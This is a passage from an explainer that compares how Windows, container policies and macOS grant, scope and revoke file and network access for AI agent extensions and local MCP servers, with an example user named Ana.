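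| Scope | Six known folders, or folders shared separately, and the whole internet | Listed files and destinations | Broad categories, such as Documents | Declared rights and selected files |
| Revocation | A settings page for each agent | A change to the policy | A switch for each program in System Settings | Ends when the application quits, unless it saved a bookmark |
| Ordinary command-line programs | Not isolated unless packaged as an `.exe` | Covered if started inside a container | Use the grants of Terminal or the host | Outside, unless a sandboxed application starts them |

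None of these systems can recall a file that a server copied before the user revoked access. If extensions share a grant, revoking it also affects all of them. For example, if Ana distrusts one extension and turns off her assistant's access to Documents, the other extensions lose that access too, so removing the distrusted extension is the better response.

The last row matters most for MCP, because many local servers are scripts that a host starts from a command line. Windows now ships a mechanism that can confine such a script separately from the host, provided the host's developer uses it. The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt, which MXC, Claude Code and Codex all use. The permissions Ana can see in System Settings mostly describe the host, so before she installs another server on her Mac, she should check what that host and Terminal can already open.
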